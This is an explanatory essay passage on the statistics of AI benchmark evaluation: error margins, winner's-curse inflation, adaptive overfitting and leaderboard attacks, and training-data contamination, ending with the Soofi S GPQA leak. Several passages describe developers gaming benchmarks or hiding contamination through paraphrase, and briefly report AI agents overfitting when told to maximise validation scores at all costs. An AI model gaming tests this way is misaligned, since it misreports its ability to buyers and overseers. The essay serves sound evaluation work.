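NIST makes much the same distinction between a list and a population in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The publication defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. An evaluator can estimate both from the average score over the same questions, but the two estimates have different margins of error.

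A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Let *W* be the average variance of these repeated answers, and let *V* be the variance in the model's success rate from one question to the next. If the evaluator runs each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the average score is

*W* / (*nK*) for benchmark accuracy, and

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n* for generalized accuracy.

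Repeated runs can make the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark as small as the evaluator likes, but they cannot remove *V*/*n*, which arises because the benchmark's builders could have picked other questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, so *V* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6. With 500 questions, the standard errors are as follows.

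| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions. A vendor could then truthfully claim that its model beat a rival's on GPQA-Diamond, although the results would not establish that its model is better at such questions in general.

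The usual error bar, the standard deviation divided by √*n*, suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. These gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

Evaluators can also use the split between *V* and *W* to decide whether to add questions or repeat runs. NIST compares two groups of problems in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, the models answered a given question fairly consistently, but their success varied more from question to question, so adding questions would do more to improve the estimate of generalized accuracy. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the models more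 often changed their answer to the same question, so repeated runs would help more.

Generalized accuracy covers questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it is still not a success rate on the buyer's *D*. A company that wants a model to answer customers' letters would learn from GPQA-Diamond only how well the model handles difficult science questions.

### What a fixed list does better

A vendor can run a fixed list before signing a contract and know roughly where it stands. If the parties later disagree, an auditor can repeat the test. A sampled test is less predictable. A model with a true success rate of 71% would miss a 70% pass mark on 500 fresh draws about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 68% would reach it about 18% of the time. This uncertainty has a price, since a vendor may charge more or decline to bid. (A fixed list does not remove all luck, because the model's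 answers vary between runs. The contract should therefore state the harness and the number of runs.)

Using the same items also makes comparisons between models more precise. When two models are tested on different questions, one may score higher because its questions were easier. Testing both on the same questions rules this out. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the gain in precision for HumanEval, which has 164 programming exercises. For two models that score around 50%, a gap in overall scores must be about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing results exercise by exercise reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Many published gaps are smaller than that. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent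 models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

But a buyer can compare models this way without a public or permanent list, by drawing 500 new bugs and giving all of them to every candidate. A permanent list mainly helps with comparisons over time, for example with a withdrawn model that nobody can run any more.

Sometimes the requirement is to answer a fixed list of questions correctly. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test for which the authorities publish the questions, and the goal is to learn them. A buyer may likewise have cases that a model must never get wrong. A bank might require its customer service model to give the correct number for reporting a stolen card, and a software company might require that no repair reintroduce any of 40 bugs that once caused an outage. The pass mark for such cases should be 100%, and the buyer should not mind if the model has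 memorized the answers.

A bank's customers will not all use the same words to report a stolen card. A model that gives the right phone number in response to "How do I report a stolen card?" might fail when a customer writes "someone's taken my purse, what now". The bank cares about all the ways people might ask, so it needs to test a sample of them as well as the standard question.

### The objection that nobody can define *D*

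Critics of distribution requirements can point out that a general-purpose model has no agreed *D*. People use the same model to write software, plan holidays and ask about their health, and nobody has a full list of these uses or knows how often each occurs. The distribution is hard to define even for narrow tasks. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise definition of the distributions behind either the old or the new image sets.

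In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the stronger claim that nobody can adequately sample from a distribution that human intelligence generates. They argue that human intelligence and its environment are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that averages over past behaviour need not settle at values that also hold in future. They therefore think the inputs a model receives in use will always differ from its training and test data.

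The parties to a contract can avoid much of this difficulty by naming a sampling procedure instead of defining *D* directly. For instance, an outside firm could draw 500 bug reports at random each month from those the company received the month before. It would run the model on them in an agreed harness, and programmers would grade the repairs without knowing which tool had written each one. *D* is then whatever population this procedure samples. Nobody has to describe the bugs in advance, and a vendor cannot store answers to reports that did not yet exist when it delivered the model.

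Last month's bugs may not resemble next month's, as Landgrebe and Smith argue. But a buyer who samples bugs every month will usually notice within a month or two if the model stops repairing enough of them, and does not need to predict all human behaviour to do so. The same argument counts at least as strongly against a published test set, which is usually a sample of older inputs and does not change when the work does.

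A sampling procedure needs very careful wording, as later work on ImageNet showed. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of annotators who agreed that an image showed the object named in its label, then chose new images with the same levels of agreement as the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this method was flawed because, with only about ten annotators per image, some unclear images got high agreement by luck. This happened more often among the new candidates because the builders of ImageNet had already removed most unclear images from the original set.

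Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will come up heads every time and seem to match the rigged ones. When the researchers showed each image to 40 annotators, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. If a contract used a test with the same flaw, a vendor could lose about 8 points because the test was harder than either party intended.

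Sampling also requires inputs to draw from. A company launching a new service has no past requests, and a good model may change what people ask of it. Once programmers trust a tool with simple bugs, they may start giving it difficult ones. The company could begin with a small trial and sample from the requests it receives.

Certifying a general-purpose model for everyone is harder because the regulator has no single stream of requests to sample. It could choose several uses, such as answering medical questions and repairing software, and set a separate requirement for each. Someone would still have to decide which uses to include and how much failure to accept in each. A fixed test set involves the same decisions, but its builders may have made them without considering the regulator's purpose. For example, a subject with twice as many of MMLU's 14,042 questions as another counts twice as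 much toward the overall percentage, whether or not people ask about it more often.

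## Selecting and tuning models on a reused test set

A developer can raise a model's score without training on any test item by testing several versions and keeping the one that scores best. The winning score is then partly luck, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the developer also uses the results to decide what to try next, information about the test set gradually enters the model through those decisions.

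Researchers commonly select and tune models on the same test set they use to report results. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, checks a model against the ImageNet validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*). Researchers generally report ImageNet results on those same images.

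### The best of several equal candidates

Suppose a developer tests *N* candidates that all have the same true success rate μ. Treat their scores as independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so that candidate *i* scores μ + σ*Z*ᵢ, where *Z*ᵢ is a standard normal variable. Let *M* be the largest of the *Z*ᵢ. For any *t* > 0,

exp(*t* E[*M*]) ≤ E[exp(*tM*)] ≤ *N* exp(*t*²/2).

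The first inequality is Jensen's. The second holds because the largest of *N* positive numbers is at most their sum, and each exp(*tZ*ᵢ) has expected value exp(*t*²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

E[*M*] ≤ (ln *N*)/*t* + *t*/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *N*), where it equals √(2 ln *N*). The winner's expected score therefore exceeds the true rate by at most σ√(2 ln *N*), and for large *N* the excess is close to that bound.

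The formula overestimates the expected value of *M* when *N* is small, so it is better to use the exact value. The table gives exact values for a test of 500 items and a true success rate of 70%, for which σ is 2.05 points.

| Candidates | √(2 ln *N*) | Exact factor | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
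| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 6.6 points |

With 20 candidates, the developer can expect to report almost 74% for a model that solves 70% of new items. Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates, and going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds only 1.5 points.

The candidates need not be different models. They can be 20 prompts for one model, or 20 settings of a harness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the resulting gap the winner's curse. They distinguish the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance a user should expect, on fresh tasks, from the whole procedure of searching for a prompt and deploying the result. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reporting the winner's score could change the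 conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. (Developers can exploit luck with voters in much the same way, by testing private variants on Chatbot Arena.)

### Repeated attempts at a pass mark

The model from the previous section with a true success rate of 68% had about an 18% chance of reaching a 70% pass mark on 500 items. If a developer submits ten equally good variants and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

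1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86%.

The test now usually accepts this model, when before it usually rejected it, even though none of the variants is better than 68%. The buyer could correct for this by raising the pass mark, but would need to know how many variants the developer tried, which usually only the developer knows.

Real variants are less independent than this. They all answer the same 500 items, and if they come from the same base model, they will mostly solve the same ones. Items that happen to suit one variant probably suit the others too, and this shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together without affecting which variant wins. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gap between the winner and the average variant is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the inflation from 20 variants falls from 3.8 points to 1.9. The chance that at least one of ten variants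 passes falls from 86% to about 44%, which is still more than twice the chance for a single attempt.

### When each attempt depends on the last

The previous section used Hoeffding's inequality to find the margin of error for one model. It extends easily to *k* models if the developer fixes all of them before seeing any results:

P(at least one score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*n*ε²).

On a 500-item test set, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 6.1 percentage points for one model, 8.2 for 20 models and 10.3 for 1,000. Because the margin grows so slowly, the same test set can be used to compare many models, provided nobody uses the results to design new ones.

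Adaptive overfitting can begin when a developer uses earlier test scores to decide what to build next. The 21st model may then depend on the first 20 scores, so it can't be listed in advance. Applying the inequality to every model the developer might have built, given every possible series of scores, makes the margin too wide to be useful. A score on 500 items can take 501 values, so there are 501²⁰ possible series of 20 scores, and using that number as *k* gives a margin of about 36 points.

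This does not prove that errors of that size occur. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that large ones can, using an attack on the sort of leaderboard that Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, was running. Participants submit answers to test questions whose correct answers are secret, and the leaderboard returns a score. For yes-or-no questions the attack works as follows:

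1. Submit *k* sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set of answers matches the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 500 questions and 500 random submissions, about 250 sets are kept, with an average score of around 51.8%. Their majority vote scores about 71%. The attacker can therefore pass a 70% threshold without reading any questions, but would still get about half of any new questions wrong.

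Blum and Hardt prove that the advantage grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so an organiser who publishes exact scores needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of submissions. Adding suitable random noise to the scores reduces the test set size needed. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) report that, at a fixed level of accuracy, the best achievable growth in test set size is √*k* for unrestricted adaptive questions and only log *k* when the models are fixed in advance. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten but only doubles log *k*.

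### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less information. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 1 point and the previous best is 70%, submissions that score 70.9% and 40% both get back 70%.

The rule works because it limits how many different sequences of replies a participant can receive. A score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, and between rises the replies carry no new information. The organiser can count all the models a participant could have built from such replies and apply the inequality for fixed candidates to all of them. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participant uses. No method can achieve an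 error smaller than order √(log(*k*)/*n*).

The majority-vote attack does poorly against this rule. Only about seven of 500 random submissions would set a new record even with no margin, so the attacker can identify about seven useful sets of answers instead of 250. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

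The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and participants never learn how their other submissions did. It also assumes that each participant has a single account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that someone who opens a new account for every submission can run the majority-vote attack again. It also calculates that the guarantee needs about a million test items to keep the error to 1 point. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack that the Ladder doesn't stop. The attacker tries input variables one at a time, keeps the one that produced the last published jump in score, and then looks for a second variable to add to it. This can produce a model built entirely on chance correlations, because the Ladder still reveals the score whenever it jumps.

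Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). An analyst can study a training set freely but can query a secret holdout set only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If the answers roughly agree, it returns the training-set answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the comparison and limits the number of disagreements it will report. Its guarantee holds for many questions as long as the analyst rarely overfits. The method is harder to apply to language models because it requires the training and holdout sets to be samples from the same distribution.

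### How much harm reuse has done

These results describe the worst case, and for about a decade the measured harm was much smaller. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found that gains on the old sets carried over. Each point of accuracy gained on the old set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, according to a summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). They compared the public leaderboard, which participants could consult while they worked, with the final ranking on separate data.

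Several explanations may each be partly true. Mania and colleagues argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that image models make highly similar predictions, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than if their predictions were independent. This is the effect of correlated scores described above. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who look only for clear improvements over the previous best are in effect unintentionally following the Ladder. Candidates also differ in quality, so the top scorer often ranks first because it is better.

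Fregonara and colleagues measured that last effect by training 36,000 small models for image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model, each with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). They then compared the version that scored best on the test set with the one they would have picked using separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, the two scored equally well on the test set in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same version. Choosing on the test set raised scores there by an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the advantage did not carry over to the new pictures that Recht and colleagues had collected. On MRPC, a small collection of sentence pairs that a model must classify as paraphrases or not, the gain was between 1.0 and 1.6 points.

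These figures are for one random search over 30 settings. They leave out the choices that build up gradually across many research groups, and a search that learns from its earlier results could do more damage. The language models were also small by current standards, at 12 to 142 million parameters.

Bertran and colleagues tested a more adaptive search, in which AI agents based on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, from predicting income from census data to training a small language model. The agents used validation set scores to improve their models over as many as several hundred rounds, and overfitted very little. They did about as well when the only feedback was whether a new model beat the previous best. With this restricted feedback, the final models' scores on the validation data and on separate holdout data differed by 0 to 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

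To explain this, Bertran and colleagues asked how much information a successful strategy contains. They compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (fragments of text) and gave it to a fresh agent with access to the training data but not the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or did better. A prompt that short can hold little information about particular test items. But when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents performed over 10% better on the validation data than on the holdout data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A firm pass mark gives a developer an incentive much closer to that instruction.

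Many modern leaderboards report results for each task as well as an overall score, and users may weight the tasks as they like. A submission can then set a record under one weighting but not another, so even a Ladder-style rule has to release new information much more often. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of test items needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the √*k* level required for unrestricted adaptive questions.

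Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks. Each submission used a random rule to send every question to one of two existing models, and the attacker combined the rules that looked promising by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. With overall scores, the final system ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 1% to 76% of trials, depending on the benchmark. With task-by-task scores, this happened in 88% to 100% of trials. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

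### Practising the kind of question on the test

Another reason the reassuring ImageNet results may not apply to language models is that each developer assembles its own training data and can include any amount of practice for a known benchmark. Most of the ImageNet models were trained on the same pictures. For example, a language-model developer might generate a million school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. This differs from memorising the answers, because none of the problems need be in the test, but the model will probably score higher than an equally capable one that had less practice.

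Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as cheating. Practice on mathematics problems may well make a model better at mathematics, which some users want. But unequal practice makes comparisons between models unfair, so the paper proposes giving every model the same additional training on relevant examples before testing it.

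Giving models the same preparation before testing them is a sensible way to compare how much they could achieve. The comparison is useful to a buyer who plans to train the model further, but less so to one who will use it as delivered. If a model performs well on the tasks a buyer of the second kind needs, it matters little whether that ability came from targeted training. But benchmark gains from such training may not carry over to those tasks.

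### Why stable rankings do not rescue a pass mark

Much of the reassuring evidence concerns rankings. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set raised all the models' scores by similar amounts and almost never changed their order. They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune this way and report it openly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that accuracy fell but the order of the language models stayed largely the same.

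If a buyer only wants the best of several models, it does little harm when every score is 2 points too high. But if the buyer sets a pass mark, the same inflation lets in models that should have failed. With a pass mark of 84% on MRPC, four of the eight models that Fregonara and colleagues tested would have passed on average when tuned on separate data, and six when tuned on the test set. In the ranking, only two of the weaker models swapped places.

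Rankings are also reliable only if all developers tune about equally hard. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one tuned on separate data. A pass mark may well create that imbalance, since developers whose models fall just short have the strongest reason to keep tuning.

A buyer might hope to correct for inflation by converting old scores into new ones. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that the relation was close to a straight line:

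new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

By this formula, a model would have needed nearly 86% on the old pictures to reach 75% on the new ones. But fitting the formula required collecting the new pictures and running every model on them. A buyer with a fresh sample could simply apply the pass mark to a model's score on that sample.

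## Test questions that appear in training data

A model usually does better on questions that were in its training data than on equally hard new ones. Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Contamination can raise a score much more than picking the best of several candidates does, and a developer can cause it without knowing.

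### How test items get into training data

Test questions enter training data most directly through copies on the web. Benchmark builders publish their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and developers collect web text in bulk. Some builders try to limit the spread. GPQA is a set of 448 science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. The *Dataset Card for GPQA* asks users not to post examples online as text or images. Developers can also remove known test questions from their data before training. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets* is a list for this purpose, and it includes GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

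Solutions and discussions of test questions are harder to remove from training data than the questions themselves. Someone may explain a question in a blog post without quoting it, so a search for the question's text misses the post. In benchmarks that test bug repair, the solution is usually online before the benchmark exists, because the builders take it from the project's public history.

Developers also train on text that other models wrote. A model that has memorised a test question may produce a slightly altered version when asked for practice exercises. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval test in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may have memorised the test questions, though some simple exercises are so common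 that it could have produced them independently.

Test questions can also enter training data through the tasks that models practise on. If a developer builds practice tasks from bugs in the same public software projects that a benchmark uses, some of those tasks may be test tasks, even if the developer never downloaded the benchmark.

All of this can happen by accident, but a developer can also train on test items deliberately and hide it. Yang and colleagues wrote a short program that has a language model reword a test question, checks the result for overlap with the original, and tries again if it finds any. A developer may also suspect some overlap and decide not to look, which is more tempting when there is a pass mark.

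When test questions appear in the training data, the score is misleading whether or not the vendor included them on purpose. A buyer who only wants to know how well the model will work therefore does not need to establish intent. Intent matters more in deciding whether to trust the vendor's other figures.

### What contamination adds to a score

The earlier formula for a model that combines memory with skill assumed that it never fails on a memorised item. To allow for such failures, let *a* be the model's success rate on items it has not seen, *c* the share of the test set that is contaminated, and *m* now the success rate on contaminated items. Then

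observed score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*.

If 30% of the items are contaminated, and the model solves 60% of unseen items and 95% of contaminated ones, its score is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 70.5%.

This model would pass a 70% threshold, although it solves only 60% of new items. The formula assumes that the contaminated items would otherwise be as hard as the rest.

The inflation is *c*(*m* − *a*), or 10.5 points in this example. With the same *c* and *m*, a model that solves 90% of unseen items would gain only 1.5 points. Contamination therefore raises weak models' scores most and narrows the gap between models. Two models with true success rates of 60% and 80% would score 70.5% and 84.5%.

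A tester who knows which items are contaminated can estimate *a* from the others. But if every item is contaminated, the score is *m*, and no clean items remain for estimating *a*.

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 how large *m* can become even if a model has seen only reworded questions. They paraphrased the questions in three benchmarks and trained small open models on the paraphrases.

| Model | Benchmark | Original score | Score after training on reworded items |
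|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. In the MMLU rows, the paraphrases changed the question but kept the answer options. Llama 2 13B still reached 85.9% when Yang and colleagues reworded the options too, and 80.9% when they translated everything into Chinese. Translating the programming solutions from Python into C raised CodeLlama 13B's score less, from 36.0% to 48.2%.

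These results are close to a worst case. The Llama models were trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times in a final round of training devoted to them, whereas an accidental copy is one document among billions in the training data.

### Detecting contamination from the training data

Developers most often look for text that overlaps with test questions. OpenAI counted a run of 13 matching words as contamination for GPT-3, and a run of 50 matching characters for GPT-4. This method is fast, but it misses questions after small changes in wording. For example, Yang and colleagues reworded a GSM8K problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. In their version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", with similar changes throughout, and a search for runs of ten matching words no longer finds the problem.

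Overlap checks also raise false alarms. Two unrelated algebra questions can share a long run of text if both ask whether a pair of statements is true and list the same four answer options.

Another method compares meanings by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tester has to choose a similarity threshold that is loose enough to catch paraphrases but strict enough that it rarely flags different questions about the same topic, such as a period of American history. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any was a rewording of it. They found overlaps with 8 to 18% of HumanEval in two popular training collections, RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data.

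In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) measured how many single-character edits would turn a piece of training code into a benchmark's solution, adjusted for length. They also compared what the programs do, since two programs that do the same thing can look different if their variables have different names. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) cites their figures for the Stack, a large public collection of code. At a similarity score above 80, the overlap was 63.4% for HumanEval and 50.8% for MBPP, another set of short Python exercises.

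Riddell and colleagues then compared how models did on the exercises most and least similar to the training code. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the gap as between 32% and 62.5%. Some of that gap probably reflects difficulty rather than memory. An exercise that asks for a list in reverse order resembles much ordinary code and is also easy, so a model would do well on it even if nobody had published the benchmark. The models tested are now several generations old.

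All of these methods require access to the training data, which most companies do not publish.

### Detecting contamination from the model

Yonatan Oren and colleagues devised a test that uses the order of a benchmark's items. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a tester can compare the probability of the test file in its published order with its probability in, say, 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, that order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. If the model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability than the random ones, it was probably trained on the file.

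A positive result is strong evidence because it does not depend on the questions being unusual or difficult. But the test would not detect contamination if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if the training data contained only scattered questions or paraphrases. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Likelihood tests check items one at a time. If a model assigns a surprisingly high probability to the exact wording of a question, or can complete the question from its first half, it may have memorised it. Yang and colleagues point out that completing a question does not prove memorisation, and that a model trained on reworded questions will not complete the originals. Stock wording also gets a high probability whether or not that particular question was in the training data, so the tester needs comparable texts that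 were certainly not in it.

A tester without access to the probabilities can compare the model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its data ends. If the model does much better on the older problems, contamination may be the reason, but the newer problems may also be harder. The tester can check this by giving both groups to an older model whose training ended before either was published. If that model does equally well on both, difficulty is a less likely explanation. Comparing dates can also miss contamination, because a new problem may be an old one reworded, and developers may add data after the cutoff they announce.

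### Rewriting a test from scratch

The most direct check is to write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write new problems without help from language models and showed each writer three GSM8K problems of the difficulty they wanted.

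The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further quality check, 1,375 remained. The researchers then removed more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because big numbers are harder for models. The final set, called GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

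Much of the work went into showing that the new test was not harder than the old one:

- Annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year OpenAI published GSM8K, did about equally well on both. They were GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models of that age solve few such problems and so have little room to do worse.)

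The models with the largest drops did 8% worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. If a model solves 80% of the 1,205 new problems, its score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a drop that large, even if the GSM8K score has a similar error. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard dropped substantially, and Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' developers were gaming the benchmark.

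A model could score lower on the new test without having memorised the old one if its developer trained it heavily on similar problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test items. Models that assigned them higher probabilities tended to show larger drops in score, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorisation contributed to the drops, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

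Even the most affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score was 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both tests.

### Evidence on recent models

Developers of the strongest models now acknowledge some memorisation. Ganhotra quotes footnotes on bug-repair scores from two 2026 releases. OpenAI's footnote for GPT-5.5 mentions evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that its memorisation screens flagged a subset of the problems. To correct a score for memorisation, a buyer would need to know how many problems the developer flagged and how the model did on the others.

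In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compare their model, Soofi S, with other open models. Soofi S beat Olmo 3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, by 10.8 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 1.1 points on LBPP, a newer programming benchmark designed with contamination in mind. A buyer who looked only at HumanEval would have thought Soofi S was much better at programming. The difference between the two results could come from contamination of HumanEval, from practice on similar exercises, or from LBPP's harder problems, on which every model in the comparison scored below 40%.

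Soofi S is also the subject of the best-documented recent case of contamination, and there the cause is known.

### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a consortium of German research institutes and companies released the model Soofi S and nearly all its training data, with funding from the German government. One collection in the data, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks have a training portion that developers may use and a test portion that they should not train on. Developers often use the training portion, which teaches a model what the questions look like and affects comparisons as the previous section described.

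Soon after the release, outsiders looking through QA-base found reworded questions from the GPQA test, including GPQA-Diamond. Droste and colleagues confirmed this and found the cause. GPQA has no training portion, but on Hugging Face its single file carries the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions as training data, and the consortium trained Soofi S on paraphrases and German translations of them. Three other benchmarks had entered QA-base in the same way, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The consortium had not reported scores on those three.

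The explanation is convincing because a developer who wanted to cheat is unlikely to have published the evidence, and the same mistake affected benchmarks that the consortium was not using.

The consortium tracked benchmark scores during training, and nothing looked wrong. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the phase that included QA-base. Over the same phase, the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and the score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Droste and colleagues write that the inflation was indistinguishable from a real gain in ability, and they do not regard such monitoring as a defence against contamination.

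The share of the 11-point rise that came from the leaked questions is unknown. If all of GPQA-Diamond was in the training data, *c* is 100% and the score does not directly measure how the model would do on new questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports the consortium's launch claim that Soofi S beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. Contamination could account for all of that lead, but better training data may explain some of it, since Soofi S also leads Nemotron by about 15 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

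In its revised report, the consortium removed GPQA and recalculated every model's average without it. It also withdrew its results on a group of benchmarks it had called "held-out", because GPQA was one of them. The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of the portions that the original publications allow for training, which should prevent this mistake. It now also searches for overlapping text between the training data and all its tests, but that search would probably have missed these questions because they were paraphrases and translations.

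According to The Decoder, Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, argued that the incident shows the open approach works, because outsiders could find the problem only by inspecting the data. He has a point, since outsiders could not find the same mistake this way in a closed model, and the model's score would probably go uncorrected. So a buyer should not assume that closed models have fewer test questions in their training data because fewer such cases come to light.

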